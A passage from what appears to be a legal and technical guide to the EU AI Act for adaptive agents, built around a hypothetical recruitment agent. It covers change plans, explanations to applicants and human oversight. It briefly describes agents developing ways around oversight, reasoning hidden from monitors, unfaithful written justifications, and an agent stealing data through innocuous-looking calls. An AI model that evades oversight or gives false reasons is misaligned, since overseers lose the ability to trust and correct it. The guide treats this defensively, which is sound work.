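Foreseen adaptation includes choosing a tool from a documented list, using information from earlier in the same session, and looking up documents before answering. None of these changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. If the provider anticipated, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks, it is not a substantial modification. An agent's ability to add tools to its own list would not count as foreseen adaptation, because the provider could not have tested tools it did not know about.

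Continued learning means that the system updates its parameters during use, for instance through further training on users' corrections. Nannini and colleagues say this may count as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test it, which fits Article 43(4). They want the provider to document whether the system is designed to keep learning, whether learning changes the copy in use, and how human oversight affects that learning. Providers could easily overlook the effect of oversight. When a recruiter overrides an applicant's rank, a learning agent may learn from the correction, so a careless override can affect later applicants too.

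Emergent drift covers changes that nobody designed, whether they come from accumulated memories, unforeseen uses of tools or ways around oversight that the agent develops. If the provider finds that such drift has affected compliance or altered the assessed purpose, the drift counts as a substantial modification. In the view of Nannini and colleagues, drift that the provider cannot detect makes a system unmarketable. In the experiments by Rath that they cite, multi-agent systems did not deteriorate at a steady rate, so six months without apparent deterioration are weak evidence about the next six.

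The hiring agent does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Its stored ratings do not change the model's parameters, as in foreseen adaptation, but they build up across sessions, which Nannini and colleagues list under drift. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is uncertain whether the protection in Article 43(4) extends to stored ratings. Whether they count as adaptation or drift probably matters little, because Article 3(23) does not mention parameters and any change the vendor properly planned falls outside it. The vendor certainly foresaw that ratings would alter rankings, because it built the feature for that purpose. But it foresaw the penalty for CV gaps only if it considered such penalties in its assessment and found one of this size acceptable.

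### Four changes to a recruitment tool

CERRE gives an example close to the hiring agent. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, which the vendor has assessed for that purpose. The HR department then starts using it to judge current employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. That is hard to dispute, since promotion is a separate use in Annex III and the vendor never validated the model on this kind of data.

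CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves the answers largely open. No official guidance settles them, so the answers below are only probable.

**Wider job roles.** The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises, without adding data or functions. This widens the purpose, because Article 3(12) includes the specific context of use in a system's intended purpose. But a substantial modification under Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system, and running other applicants through the same tool arguably changes nothing in it. On that view, the retailer has breached Article 26(1) by using the tool against its instructions, but has not modified it. In practice, the retailer would probably have to enter a new competency profile for each kind of job, which would likely be a substantial modification. The vendor could have avoided the question by assessing the tool for all roles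 at the start.

The HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. The retraining is probably not a substantial modification if the vendor planned it, tested its effect on different groups and set limits that the new version stays within. It probably is one if nobody planned it and accuracy for older applicants falls below the level that made the tool compliant.

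**Changed scoring weights.** Recruiters use the vendor's settings screen to adjust how much each factor counts and to lower the shortlist cut-off. This change is the least likely to count as a substantial modification, because the vendor built these controls and can hardly claim not to have foreseen their use. But the vendor may not have tested every setting. If recruiters can give uninterrupted employment so much weight that it decides the ranking, the risks change without any new code or data. The fault then lies mainly in the vendor's original assessment, and the simplest remedy is to have the software block settings outside the tested range.

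**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Of the four changes, this is the most likely to count as a substantial modification. The exception for learning systems in Article 43(4) probably does not apply, because replacing a model is not learning. The vendor could still have planned the replacement for the purposes of Article 3(23), but because the new model did not yet exist, it could only have set the tests that any replacement must pass. Those tests would need to include separate results for different groups, since a model that is better on average may be worse for some applicants. If the new model passes them all, the vendor has a good argument that it foresaw the change and that compliance is unaffected. A vendor without such tests should expect to do a new assessment.

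CERRE observes that routing some live users to an updated version might count as research on that version or as deployment of a modified system. The vendor can largely avoid this uncertainty by testing the new model on past applications, with no effect on current applicants.

CERRE wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not qualify. It points to EU guidance on medical-device software, which already has worked examples and a flowchart. Such lists would help most with retraining and changes to settings, where the same change may or may not qualify depending on its results.

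### How a provider's duties move to another company

In most of these examples the retailer makes the change, and that can transfer the vendor's duties to it. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service
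- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

The retailer would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and its own conformity assessment for a tool whose inner workings it may never have seen. Separate product liability rules may also make the retailer liable for harm. The vendor would no longer be the provider of the modified system but would remain the provider of the copies its other customers use.

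A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what an AI system is used for, even if the underlying model stays the same. In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and sends it CVs with a prepared prompt to get a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider because it uses the chat system for recruitment.

The rule on substantial modification is harder to apply to drift, because it covers someone who *makes* such a modification. When recruiters' ratings cause the hiring agent to drift, the recruiters have used a feature as the vendor designed it, and it would be odd to say they modified the system. The vendor therefore probably remains the provider and has to deal with the result. The case for transferring the vendor's duties to the retailer is stronger if the retailer caused the drift by bypassing the vendor's limits, for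 example by importing thousands of old ratings in bulk.

A new provider can do little without the original provider's help. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate. CERRE complained in June 2026 that the extent of this duty was unsettled, and the Digital Omnibus, adopted the following month, settled part of it. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. It is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The hiring vendor could not claim this exemption because its tool was high-risk from the start.

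Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The duty does not cover free and open-source components offered to the public, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. For the hiring vendor, the most useful term would require advance notice before the model's developer alters or retires a version, with enough time to run the replacement tests. Without that notice, the vendor may not learn that its own product has changed until a customer complains.

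CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, or make clear whether providers must watch for modifications by their customers. A supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses is exempt from the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) has no such exemption, so the supplier may still have to help if someone builds its system into a high-risk one. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, the contract between vendor and retailer should at least require each to notify the other before changing anything.

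### A hospital where the untouched systems get worse

All these rules assume that the risk appears in the system that changed. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where it appears elsewhere. The hospital uses four high-risk systems from four vendors, each with its own conformity assessment and each acceptable when it works alone. The hospital's clinical information system passes results from one to another:

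- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It sounds the alarm sooner for patients whom A rated as high-risk and later for those it rated as low-risk, so that staff do not face constant alarms.
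- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

A's vendor releases a routine update that recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's change plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score from A now corresponds to a different mix of patients. B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range their vendors validated, and C may get worse at spotting deterioration even though nobody has changed it.

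Suppose C applies its looser alarm threshold to patients with a risk below 5%. Before the update, A overestimated an 80-year-old patient's risk at 7%, which protected her by keeping her on C's stricter threshold. The updated A correctly puts her risk at 4%, so C switches to the looser one. C's vendor chose that threshold when few patients her age fell below 5%, and it may not suit someone whose decline shows up as smaller changes in pulse or blood pressure. As a result, the alarm comes late. Meanwhile, D may have relied on C's low estimate and sent her to an ordinary ward instead of intensive care.

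No vendor has clearly broken the rules on modification, but other duties still apply. Article 15(4) requires C to be as resilient as possible to errors from its interaction with other systems, and Article 72 requires its vendor to monitor performance after sale. The hospital controls C's input, so Article 26(4) requires it to ensure that the input suits C's purpose. If A counts as a component used in C, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between their vendors, but if the hospital connected the systems itself, the vendors may not know about each other.

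Another approach starts from the Commission's draft guidelines, under which linked components can count as a single system. The law firm Arthur Cox reads this as covering interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the hospital's four systems count as one, recalibrating A changes the whole system, and nobody's plan covered the effect on C. It is hard, however, to identify a provider for the whole system. The hospital is the most natural candidate because it joined the parts, but the guidelines deal with classification and do not make the hospital a provider.

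Whatever the legal answer, the hospital can hold back A's update until the vendors of B and C have tested their systems on the new scores. For this to work, A's vendor must announce updates in advance, and its change plan should list the systems known to use A's output.

### An agent that drifts into a high-risk use

Sometimes there is no earlier assessment to compare a change against. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, which nobody assessed as high-risk. HR staff rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. It is unclear when such use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. A low threshold would make a great many ordinary employers providers, while a high one would let an employer use a tool for recruitment that nobody had assessed for that purpose.

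In CERRE's most difficult case, not even the employees choose to use the assistant for high-risk work. The provider adds planning and the use of external tools, and the company connects the assistant to its information systems. If a manager then asks it to get a new shop staffed by Christmas, it might search the applicants' inbox, rank the applicants and invite the top ten to interviews, although nobody decided to use AI for recruitment. CERRE concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, and leaves open whether the provider or the company should answer for it.

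The European Commission's draft guidelines partly fill this gap. If a provider's documents and advertising present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that widely marketed general-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be hard for providers to rebut. On this approach, an assistant advertised for "every department, including HR" would have been high-risk before it processed any job application. Article 25(1)(c) would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and the duties would stay with the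 assistant's provider.

The guidelines help less if the provider clearly and consistently excluded recruitment. Article 25(1)(c) then requires someone to have modified the assistant's purpose, and an agent cannot do so because it is not a legal person. Once the company notices the rankings and keeps using them, it has chosen to change the purpose itself and should count as the new provider. Until then, perhaps nobody has a provider's duties for the rankings. The company can prevent much of this by denying the assistant access to applicants' files or requiring a person's approval before the assistant contacts anyone outside the company.

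### What a usable change plan contains

The Act does not prescribe a form for a change plan, but several of its provisions cover what such a plan would contain. Providers must describe pre-determined changes in both the technical documentation and the instructions for use. Article 17(1) requires procedures for managing modifications and a framework that sets out who is responsible for what. Under Article 12(2)(a), logs must help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification.

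CERRE sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or the organisation of oversight. Engineers can easily leave the last group out of a plan. If the retailer removes the pause before rejection emails go out, the change may affect compliance with Article 14 without altering the model.

A plan for the hiring agent might look like this. The figures are invented, and a real vendor would have to justify its own.

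| Change | What the plan permits | Test and limit | What triggers a reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ratings | Ratings by trained recruiters from the past six months | Monthly run of 1,000 fictitious applications on the retailer's copy; shortlist rates with and without a CV gap differ by at most 5 percentage points | The limit is still exceeded after the vendor clears the ratings |
| Scoring weights | Any setting from half to double the default | Vendor tests the extreme combinations before release; software refuses other settings | A customer needs a setting outside the range |
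| Retraining | Once a year, on applications for the same kinds of job | Accuracy, overall and for each tested group, stays at or above the level in the instructions | Any result falls below that level |
| Underlying model | A newer version from the same developer | Every test from the initial assessment, run on past applications | Any failed test, or a new capability that the tests do not cover |
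| Tools, job types and oversight | No change | None | Any proposed change |

The limits should be stricter than the point at which the agent would stop complying, so that the vendor has time to act. Crossing a limit does not prove that a substantial modification has occurred. With the steady decline described earlier, the gap between the two groups would probably have exceeded five points by month seven, before the applicant in the example received her low rank. The vendor could then have cleared the ratings and repeated the test. How many test applications the vendor needs to be confident that the gap exceeds five points is a statistical question.

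The vendor should compare all results with those from both the initial assessment and the latest version. It also needs to save the agent's state at each test, or it will have no earlier state to restore when the agent crosses a limit.

Finally, the plan should name the person who decides whether a change is substantial, and a deputy. The Act requires the vendor to allocate responsibilities but not to appoint a single decision-maker, though naming one is sensible because a gradual change produces no event that would force a committee to meet. This person needs the power to stop a release, and preferably no sales target that depends on the release going ahead. Each decision should be recorded with the version, the test results and the reasons, even when the decision is that nothing substantial has changed, since an authority is most likely to question that conclusion. The retailer needs a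 counterpart who can suspend the agent the same day.

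## Telling deployers and affected people what can truthfully be said

The vendor's change plan and monthly tests are of little use to the retailer or the applicants unless the vendor shares the results. The retailer relies on the instructions for use, and a rejected applicant relies on what the retailer tells her. If the vendor leaves something out of the instructions, the retailer usually cannot pass it on.

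### Writing instructions for a system that changes

Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be correct, but a figure that was right for the hiring agent in January may be wrong by August. The Act allows a digital format, so the vendor can update the figures after each monthly test and put a date and version number on each one. The vendor should keep the old editions, because a later dispute may depend on what the retailer knew at the time.

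Before writing anything, the vendor needs a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Nannini and colleagues describe this as the provider's foundational task. In their account, a typical recruitment agent schedules interviews, drafts rejection emails and screens applicants by chat, as well as ranking them. An accuracy figure for ranking does not cover chat screening, so each action needs its own entry.

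Accuracy is the hardest item to draft because Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires the vendor to state both the level it tested and the level deployers can expect, and these may differ for an adaptive system. The vendor should therefore give a range and state what it measured, how uncertain the measurement is, and how far it will let performance change before it intervenes.

The January test found equal shortlist rates for fictitious applications with and without a CV gap. With 500 applications in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points. The vendor can truthfully write that it found no difference and that the test could have missed a true difference of up to about five points, but not that the agent treats the two groups equally. The same margin applies to the change plan, which allows a measured gap of five points. If the measured gap is exactly five points,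 the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost ten. To reduce the margin to two points, the vendor would need roughly 3,000 applications in each group.

The instructions need to describe known failures with similar precision. "Results may vary" is true of every system, so it doesn't help a recruiter decide what to do. A limitation belongs in the instructions if a recruiter would do something differently after reading it. For example, a recruiter who knows that the agent ranks undated CVs unreliably can ask applicants for dates.

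The vendor should also state what it cannot explain. Article 13(3) does not list this separately, but it fits under the items on the system's limitations and its technical means of explanation. If the agent attaches a written reason to each rank, recruiters need to know how far to trust that reason.

The entries for the hiring agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item in Article 13(3) | Sample entry |
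|---|---|
| (a) Provider | The vendor's name and address, and a contact who can identify the version the retailer was running on a given day |
| (b)(i) Purpose | Ranks applications for sales and warehouse jobs in Germany. Not for promotion, dismissal or other kinds of job |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In January 2028 the agent and experienced recruiters preferred the same applicant in 78% of 2,000 pairs (margin of error: 2 points). The vendor withdraws any version that scores below 75%. In 95% of repeat runs, an unchanged application moved by no more than 15 places. Hidden text in a CV raised its rank in 4 of 100 test attacks |
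| (b)(iii) Known risks | Recruiters' ratings can lead the agent to penalise CV gaps or part-time work. Ratings of shortlisted applicants alone cannot correct a rank that was wrongly low |
| (b)(iv) Means of explanation | The agent writes a reason for each rank, which may not match what determined the rank. Do not copy it into letters to applicants. On a saved version, the vendor can test whether changing a detail changes the result |
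| (b)(v) Groups | Shortlist rates in January: 20% with a CV gap and 20% without (margin of error on the difference: 5 points). Too few test cases to report results for applicants over 60 |
| (b)(vi) Data | Needs CVs in German with dates for each job. The vendor does not know whether the underlying model's training data included job applications |
| (b)(vii) Interpretation | A rank compares an applicant with others in the same month. It is not a probability of success in the job, and ranks from different months are not comparable |
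| (c) Planned changes | Stored ratings from the past six months; weights from half to double the default; yearly retraining; a newer model from the same developer after a full retest. If the measured gap between groups exceeds 5 points, the vendor clears the ratings |
| (d) Oversight | Recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications before any rejection goes out |
| (e) Maintenance | Monthly test on the retailer's copy; written notice before each update; expected lifetime of three years; no special hardware |
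| (f) Logs | Where to find the rank, version and settings for each application, and how to read them |

A sales department may want to remove the unflattering entries, but the entry on CV gaps protects the vendor as well as applicants, because a retailer that knows about the risk can watch for it.

### The draft standard on transparency

No harmonised standard yet shows vendors how to write such entries. The European standards bodies have split the combined draft of early 2026 into three parts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists transparency separately as prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's project listing, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes this draft as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that market AI systems or put them into service.

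Transparency seems to be the slowest of the three parts. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May. The German edition of the oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, is dated September. DIN's project page for the transparency part, *AI trustworthiness framework*, dates the draft January 2027. The page still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", which Nannini and colleagues also use, so it is easy to pick up the wrong document. Even if the January date holds, vendors will have little time between the final text and the start of the duties in December 2027.

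A vendor can borrow vocabulary from two international documents that are already available, ISO/IEC 12792 on types of transparency information and ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability. Following them does not create a presumption of conformity.

### What the applicant can ask for

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, the retailer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant can also obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of an Annex III system's output, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

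Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only as part of an Annex I product, such as many medical devices. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already provides that right for some automated decisions.

Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The recitals give online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information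 about the logic involved", and the retailer must already give her such information when it collects her data.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. A German lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if, in Arthur Cox's summary of the test, a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise only the lender would have a duty to explain, and it usually lacks the information the bureau holds.

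The retailer runs the hiring agent itself, but the same reasoning makes it hard to rely on a human who is involved only in name. Suppose the agent shortlists 80 of 400 applicants and recruiters read only those 80. For the other 320, the ranking is in effect the decision, even if a recruiter clicks "reject all", so Article 22 very probably applies. For the 80 whose files recruiters genuinely assess, Article 86 is the more likely basis for an explanation.

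The retailer may also struggle to justify the automated rejections. Spending five minutes on each of the other 320 applications would take about 27 hours a month, so it is hard to call automation necessary. Consent is also doubtful, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and an applicant who needs the job may not feel able to refuse.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a different part of the Digital Omnibus package from the one that amended the AI Act. One change would have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would weaken the argument based on the 27 hours.

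As of December 2026, Article 22 has not changed. An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's proposed changes to the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks had stopped because of a split in its largest group.

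The package could also affect requests for access to personal data. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, reports that organisations could refuse or charge for manifestly unfounded or excessive requests. In November, Turki (2026) reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The retailer should plan on the current text and check it again before launching the agent in January 2028.

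### A meaningful explanation after Dun & Bradstreet

The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this breached the GDPR, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it considered the information sufficient.

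The case then reached another Austrian court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers, so that the woman could check the company's account. She had good reason to check it, because the information the company had given her showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her being refused.

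The Court of Justice ruled that the woman had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company had to explain the result even if the process was complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain any difference between the result it disclosed and the actual profiling.

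A company can still object that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, sums up the duty as making clear which data the company used and how.

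### Explaining a decision without knowing the inner cause

The retailer can probably satisfy Article 86 by explaining the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, even if nobody knows why the model produced a particular rank. The article requires an explanation of the decision, which includes what the retailer did with the rank. For the rejected applicant, the most important element may be that recruiters read only 80 applications and hers was not among them. The retailer knows this for certain, and she can challenge it without knowing anything about language models.

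The GDPR probably requires more when the decision is solely automated. The words "actually applied" rule out a general description of how such systems are supposed to work, and the Court said the explanation must cover the result as well as the mechanism. Dun & Bradstreet was keeping its formula secret, so the Court did not have to consider a company that had no such formula to disclose. One could still conclude that a company may not use a model for solely automated decisions if it cannot state the model's principles.

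That conclusion seems too strict, because the Court did not ask for the inner cause. A complete trace of a language model's calculations would fail the Court's test for the same reason as a bare formula. The vendor can, however, act on the Court's suggestion about changing the data. It restores the saved August version, runs the applicant's file 200 times against the same month's applications, then repeats this with one detail changed.

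Suppose her CV has a two-year gap. The vendor moves the dates of her existing jobs so that they follow one another without a break, because adding another job would also add experience. If the agent shortlists the original CV in 18 of 200 runs and the altered one in 92 of 200, the gap very probably mattered. The retailer can tell her this without knowing whether the recruiters' ratings, the model or the settings caused the difference.

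This method can still mislead if the retailer chooses what to report. Adding a forklift licence might also have got her onto the shortlist, and a letter that mentioned only the licence would be accurate but hide the gap. The vendor should decide which changes to test before looking at any complaint, and the retailer should report every change that made a clear difference. If nobody saved the August version, the retailer cannot explain her case this way and may be unable to meet the Court's standard, which is a good reason not to let the agent reject anyone on its own.

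### How far to trust a model's written reasons

The agent's own explanations would be easier to obtain, but they are not a reliable record of what determined the rank. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a vendor can also have the model write a short justification afterwards. The later justification is the less reliable of the two, because the model already has the result and only has to produce a plausible account of it.

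Recent research suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An instruction never to mention age or career breaks might therefore change what the hiring agent writes but not how it ranks candidates. This is an inference, because the institute tested general abilities and safety, not recruitment.

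Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Replacing the underlying model with a better one could therefore make the rankings more accurate but the written reasons less complete. A vendor who makes that change should retest both the rankings and the written reasons.

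Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, do not yet solve the problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. His team has made more progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The hiring vendor might use such a tool to decide what to test. For example, if the tool often shows activity related to career breaks, the vendor could test how its system treats them. But the vendor should not send the tool's output to an applicant as the reason for her rejection.

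The vendor can check the agent's written reasons by changing details in applications. If the agent attributes a low rank to a lack of recent shop experience, the vendor can add that experience and have the agent rank the application again. If the rank barely moves over repeated runs, the reason was wrong or incomplete. The vendor should also change details the agent never mentions, such as CV gaps, because a written reason can be true and still omit the factor that mattered most. Good results over several hundred applications would show that the reasons are usually reliable, but not that the reason given for a particular applicant's rank is correct.

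A false explanation can do more harm than no explanation. An applicant who is told that she lacked recent experience may take a course instead of contesting the decision, and a recruiter who reads the same explanation has less reason to open her file. Telling them "we do not know" would have given both a reason to look further. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case could at least see that the refusal contradicted the company's account of her good credit. A plausible but false reason from the hiring agent would match the rejection, so nobody would notice a contradiction.

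### The letter to the rejected applicant

Assume that the vendor's August test has found the fall in shortlisting described earlier, from 20% to 12% for applications with a CV gap, and that nobody has yet re-run the applicant's file. The retailer could write:

> You applied to us for a job as a sales assistant in August 2028. We use an AI system to rank applications. It ranked 400 that month, and our recruiters read only the top 80. Yours came 212th, so nobody read it before we rejected you. The system used your CV and your answers on the application form. Ratings that our recruiters gave earlier applicants also influence its rankings. We do not know why the system ranked you 212th, and neither does the company that supplies it. In a test that month, it shortlisted 20% of applications without a gap in the CV but only 12% of similar applications with one. Your CV has a two-year gap. We do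 not yet know whether this affected your rank, but we have asked the supplier to test it and will send you the result. A recruiter who has not seen your rank will now read your application and can change the decision. You can send us anything you would like her to consider. You can also contest the decision or complain to the data protection authority.

If the saved version produces 18 and 92 shortlistings in 200 runs, the retailer should send her both numbers and tell her that the gap very probably lowered her chances. If no saved version exists, the retailer should tell her so and not promise a test.

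The retailer should avoid several more familiar sentences:

| What the retailer cannot truthfully write | Why |
|---|---|
| "You lacked relevant recent experience." | This is the agent's own wording, and nobody has checked it |
| "Our recruiters carefully considered your application." | Nobody read it |
| "The system treats all applicants equally." | The August test found a large difference |
| "The gap in your CV is the reason we rejected you." | Nobody has tested this on her file, and even a clear test result would establish only a probable influence |
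| "A stronger candidate would have got the job anyway." | No recruiter has compared her with the people on the shortlist |
| "We cannot explain the ranking because the software is a trade secret." | The supplier does not know the reason either, and a real secret would have to go to the authority or a court |

The retailer's lawyers will probably want to delete the sentence about the 20% and 12%, because it could support a discrimination claim. Deleting it would be risky, because the test result is the best available evidence of how the agent was treating applications like hers, and without it she would have little basis for contesting the ranking. The letter would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to explain the principles the agent "actually applied".

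## Arranging human oversight that a person can carry out

The retailer admits in its letter that nobody read the application before it sent the rejection. The vendor may have built every control Article 14 requires, but the retailer decides which files its recruiters open, when they open them, and whether they can still change the result.

### What to oversee

A deployer can have people check each action, a sample of actions, or the system's overall behaviour. Checking each action gives people a chance to correct every error, but it takes the most work. Checking a sample shows how often the system errs but leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected. Overall figures, such as monthly shortlist rates for candidates with and without a CV gap, can reveal a fault that no single file would. A recruiter who opens one low-ranked file and finds a two-year gap may well think the rank reasonable, and a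 colleague who opens the next file may think the same.

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that people have to oversee agents action by action. An agent with permission to read, export and delete data can steal it through three calls that each look harmless. Sirkkavaara wants software to permit, refuse or refer every consequential action, and to show how uncertain each risk score is. A score of 0.4 calls for more caution if the risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is between 0.35 and 0.45.

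Sirkkavaara promotes a tool that does this, and wrongly assigns Article 14's duty to deployers. In the example, a reviewer who sees the three calls separately will probably approve all three, so the reviewer needs to see them as a sequence.

Remy Wehrung replied under the post that one should first ask why anyone gave a single agent all three permissions. That is the better starting point, because removing a permission takes little effort, and nobody has to monitor deletions if the agent cannot make them. Wehrung added that banks do not review every keystroke. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and pass a small fraction to people, which is probably the most that a deployer with a busy agent can manage.

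### When to step in

Approval in advance suits actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a rejection email, since the applicant may accept another job the next day. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, recommends stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are difficult to reverse, high-risk or highly autonomous.

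Live monitoring works if a person can follow the system and stop it partway without making things worse. Someone can monitor a slow warehouse robot this way, but not an agent that sends 300 emails a minute.

Reviewing results afterwards is enough where the deployer can still correct them, and it is the only way to find faults that appear across many cases. The retailer could let the agent rank applications unsupervised, hold each rejection until a recruiter has read the file, and compare shortlist rates at the end of the month. If reading all 320 remaining files is too much work, the retailer could hold only those where the agent's rank varies a lot between repeat runs, plus a random sample. The unread rejections would still raise the problem under Article 22 GDPR.

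### Who oversees, and with what power

Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms. For the hiring agent, competence should at least mean that the recruiter can judge an application for a warehouse job without seeing how the agent ranked it. Training has to cover this agent, including its tendency to penalise CV gaps and the unreliability of its written reasons. A recruiter who needs the sales director's consent to delay a shortlist lacks authority, even if the job description grants it. Support includes enough time, a contact at the vendor and a trained substitute during holidays.

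The overseer must be a human being, so a second AI system can filter cases for the overseer but cannot take the overseer's place. This may be hard to enforce. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. They were not overseers under the Act, but they had a similar task because they had to judge each item in a large volume of machine output. McClune also complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is and that companies usually pick someone who already works for them.

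The overseer's powers need to be defined just as concretely. A recruiter overrides the hiring agent by moving an applicant up the list. She reverses its decision by withdrawing a rejection, which helps only while the job is open. If she stops the agent after it has invited six of ten candidates to interviews, someone has to know which four are still waiting. A safe stop would block further messages, keep the files and produce a list of unfinished cases.

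Under Article 26(5), the retailer must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk as defined in the Act. If the overseer can only report upwards, days may pass before anyone acts. A written mandate to suspend use also protects the overseer, who may face personal liability under national law.

### Staffing 12,000 actions a day

The hiring agent's 400 applications a month are manageable, but an agent at a hypothetical temporary staffing agency might take 12,000 actions a day. It screens applicants, answers their messages, offers shifts and changes bookings. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each action can check 210 a day by working seven hours without a break.

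| What people approve in advance | Reviews a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
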